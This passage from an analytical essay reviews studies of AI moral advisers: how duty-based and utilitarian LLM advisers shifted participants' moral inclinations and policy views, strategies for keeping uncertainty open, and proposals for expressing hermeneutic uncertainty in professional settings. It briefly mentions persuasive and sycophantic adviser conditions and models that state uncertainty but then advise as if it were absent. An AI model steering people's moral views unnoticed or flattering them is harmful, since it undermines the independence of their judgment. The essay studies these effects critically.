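*U* measures the person's utilitarian inclination and *D* her inclination towards duty. Someone who rejects the harm in 5 of the first ten dilemmas and 9 of the second ten has a *U* of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a *D* of 0.5 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.83. The second set is needed because a person who accepts harm in the first may care about the overall result, or may just not mind harm very much.

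The first study had 124 participants, who judged the dilemmas three times. They first judged them without help. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the advisers before judging it, and two weeks after that they judged the dilemmas alone again. The table shows their average scores on a standardised scale where 0 is roughly the overall average.

| Adviser | Inclination | Before | With the adviser | Two weeks later |
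|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-based | Duty | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duty-based | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Duty | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each adviser strengthened the inclination it argued for and did not significantly change the other. The effects were large. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 82% of people with the duty-based adviser had a stronger inclination towards duty than the average person with the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, the figure was about 70%.

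About 72% of the shift towards duty and 81% of the shift towards utilitarianism remained after two weeks. The declines were similar in size (0.23 and 0.16), so the study gives little reason to think that one kind of influence lasts longer than the other. Lyu and colleagues conclude instead that only the shift towards duty faded, because only its decline was statistically significant (p = 0.017, compared with p = 0.116 for the shift towards utilitarianism).

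They also conclude that people had absorbed the arguments rather than merely complying. This is less certain, because participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, and some may have remembered what they decided with the adviser and stuck to it. New dilemmas in the final session would have tested whether people had adopted a principle or only a set of answers. The study had no group without an adviser, but practice alone cannot explain why the two groups moved in different directions.

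The second study added a group who judged the dilemmas alone, and had 274 participants from the United States. Compared with that group, people with the duty-based adviser had a stronger duty-based inclination and a weaker utilitarian one. The utilitarian adviser again strengthened only the utilitarian inclination. Participants then rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, compulsory organ donation, a ban on most private gun ownership, and the torture of terrorists. The advisers had no instructions to discuss any of these policies.

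Lyu and colleagues estimated each adviser's indirect effect on views about each policy by multiplying the adviser's effect on a moral inclination by that inclination's association with those views. The duty-based adviser, through its effect on the inclination towards duty, reduced intentions to vote for all 11 policies and agreement with 10 of them. On a seven-point scale, this indirect effect lowered agreement by 0.52 for abortion rights, 0.44 for compulsory vaccination and 0.31 for the torture of terrorists. The utilitarian adviser had no significant indirect effect on views about any policy.

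The second part of this calculation is only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the advisers but not the moral inclinations. If religious people tend both to reject harm in dilemmas and to oppose abortion, for example, the association would overstate how much rejecting harm affects views on abortion. Directly comparing the policy ratings of people with and without the adviser would be more convincing, but the main text gives only the indirect effects.

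Oddly, the same moral outlook also counts against both gun control and torture. Lyu and colleagues think that people with a stronger sense of duty are wary of taking part in anything that might be wrong, and so prefer to leave things as they are. All 11 proposals were for new policies, so the study cannot separate opposition to change from opposition to the policies themselves. Asking some participants whether to abolish an existing policy would help. If the explanation is right, a caseworker who often discussed ethics with a duty-based adviser might become more reluctant to remove any child from home, even if the adviser never mentioned child protection.

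These findings do not show that people's new judgments were worse, or that AI advice is more persuasive than human advice. Wolff's doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg includes four studies of moral advice, and in all of them AI and human advisers were about equally persuasive. In the fourth, people made a decision, received advice and decided again. They changed their minds much more often when the advice opposed their first choice, and those who found the advice helpful were more likely to change their minds.

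One model can influence a whole profession, whereas a human adviser influences only a few people. If every member of the boy's case conference has consulted the same duty-based adviser, their agreement is no longer independent support for keeping him at home. Writing down their judgments before the meeting wouldn't restore that independence, because the adviser would already have influenced them.

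### Advisers that keep the question open

An adviser could instead try not to push people towards an answer. Greco, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Staying with the Uncertainty*, compare three strategies for this:

- **Perspective-multiplying** adds viewpoints. An adviser might ask how the boy's sister would see his removal.
- **Tension-preserving** keeps conflicting values in view. The adviser might describe what his safety and his life with his mother each require, without suggesting that one cancels the other.
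- **Process-reflecting** turns to how the person is thinking. The adviser might ask the caseworker why the arrest made her so much surer.

The researchers tested these three strategies in simulated conversations, alongside an ordinary adviser, a persuasive one and a sycophantic one. One language model played the adviser, and another played a person facing an ethical dilemma, who filled in a questionnaire before and after the conversation. All six advisers produced recognisably different conversations. The three uncertainty strategies differed in the quality of engagement they sustained, but not in how much the simulated people revised their positions.

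Both speakers were language models, so the results show that a model can follow these strategies but don't show that the strategies help people. A simulated person has nothing at stake and won't get annoyed by repeated questions. The results also depended on how the researchers created the simulated people. Characters described in plain statements started with a more realistic range of opinions, while characters described through stories changed their minds more realistically. No model was best at playing all the characters.

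Prompting can fairly easily make a model mention uncertainty. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) instructed four models to reason about a dilemma in five steps: name a protagonist, list everyone affected, follow the consequences two steps ahead, state what is uncertain, and then choose. Without these instructions, some models chose without mentioning any unknowns in up to 72% of 100 dilemmas. With them, the figure fell to between 1% and 24%. The share of answers that mentioned at most one affected party fell from as much as 31% to under 1%. Since the instructions asked for both uncertainties and affected parties, the improvement mostly shows that the models complied. It doesn't show that the stated uncertainty affected their choices or would affect a reader's.

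Models often state an uncertainty and then give advice that ignores it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* found that models hardly ever express indecision, even when given the option, and *What Did They Mean?* (2026) describes a related pattern in everyday advice. In 63 of 72 responses about ambiguous social situations, models recommended an action that assumed an interpretation the evidence did not support. For example, when a user wondered whether a friend had forgotten a debt or was avoiding it, Gemini hedged, then recommended a gentle, direct conversation.

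That example is debatable, because a gentle conversation is a sensible way to find out which interpretation is right. Advice can be definite without assuming one interpretation if it suits several or would help to choose between them. The advice to ask if any relatives could take the boy, for example, is good whether his mother has had one bad year or has a violent partner who keeps coming back.

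### Which uncertainties need words

*Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that shares three authors with *Staying with the Uncertainty*, makes a broader case against relying only on numbers. It distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which more information could in principle reduce, from hermeneutic uncertainty, which exists when people can legitimately interpret the same situation in several ways. Moral uncertainty is an important case of hermeneutic uncertainty, and the paper attributes it to the unfinished nature of human values rather than to ignorance.

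In the main example Delacroix and colleagues use, a patient keeps visiting her doctor with vague and changing complaints, which may be a sign of domestic abuse. A system could give probabilities for various illnesses, but the doctor also has to decide how to interpret symptoms that trauma may have shaped, what to write in the record, and whether to ask about abuse when asking could put the patient at risk. Delacroix and colleagues suggest that the system should prompt the doctor to consider the patient's family life and to give her more time to talk. In another example, a system that comments on a student's essay marks which remarks concern the writing and which depend on a contested cultural interpretation.

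Delacroix and colleagues argue that a number directs attention to one variable, while an open question broadens it. Professionals who only see numbers may gradually lose the ability to notice what the numbers leave out. The right way to express an uncertainty also depends on professional norms that keep changing, so system designers cannot settle it in advance. The researchers therefore propose "participatory refinement", in which professionals repeatedly discuss and revise the kinds of uncertainty a system expresses, the wording it uses and the conditions that trigger a message. When the subject is domestic abuse, doctors, ethicists and patient advocates might do this together. The researchers concede that this process takes time, while such systems are usually bought to save it.

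*Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2025) replaces numerical confidence with a few categories and a moral reason in plain language. Under its rules, a system acts cautiously when uncertainty is high, refers ambiguous cases to human experts and acknowledges its limits. Replacing numbers with categories loses information that people need. A caseworker who thinks removal is justified above a 15% risk of serious harm cannot tell whether "moderate risk" is above or below that.

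Delacroix and colleagues avoid this mistake because they want systems to express both kinds of uncertainty. The experiment with displayed uncertainty supports keeping the numbers, at least for questions that have an answer. Even their message about family life needs a threshold for how likely abuse must be before the message appears. Setting that threshold is a moral choice, as was setting the one for removing the boy. Their proposal would at least have professionals and patient advocates make that choice instead of a software company.

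The experiment with narrative explanations did not test Delacroix and colleagues' idea, which limits its force as an objection. They want words that raise doubts and prompt further questions, but GPT-4o's explanations all supported its prediction, and participants could not ask questions or find out anything new. The experiment does show that fluent text can increase reliance without improving accuracy, so a professional panel's approval of the wording would not be enough to show that the wording helps.

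The studies of moral advisers support one part of their case, that it matters who chooses which uncertainties a system raises. If conversations about invented dilemmas can shift people's moral inclinations, a system that repeatedly raises some uncertainties and omits others may shift them too. But members of a profession can all overlook the same thing. Caseworkers who all regard removing a child as the safe choice, for example, might never ask the system to mention the harm that foster care can do.

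Delacroix and colleagues also worry that mathematical methods for handling moral uncertainty favour agreement over dialogue. This may happen if a system reports only the final score. But if two caseworkers can see that one gives family rights a credence of 0.4 and the other 0.1, they can discuss why they differ. Delacroix and colleagues offer no experiment on this point or on their claim that numbers erode professional skill, which would take years of observation to establish.

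A shorter experiment could test their central proposal without assuming that moral questions have known answers. Researchers could give caseworkers the same realistic file with a risk score alone, with a score and its margin of error, or with a score and questions written by experienced colleagues. The caseworkers could request more information, which would include an important fact missing from the file, such as an aunt willing to take the boy. The researchers could then count how many caseworkers found her and check whether those who did changed their plans.
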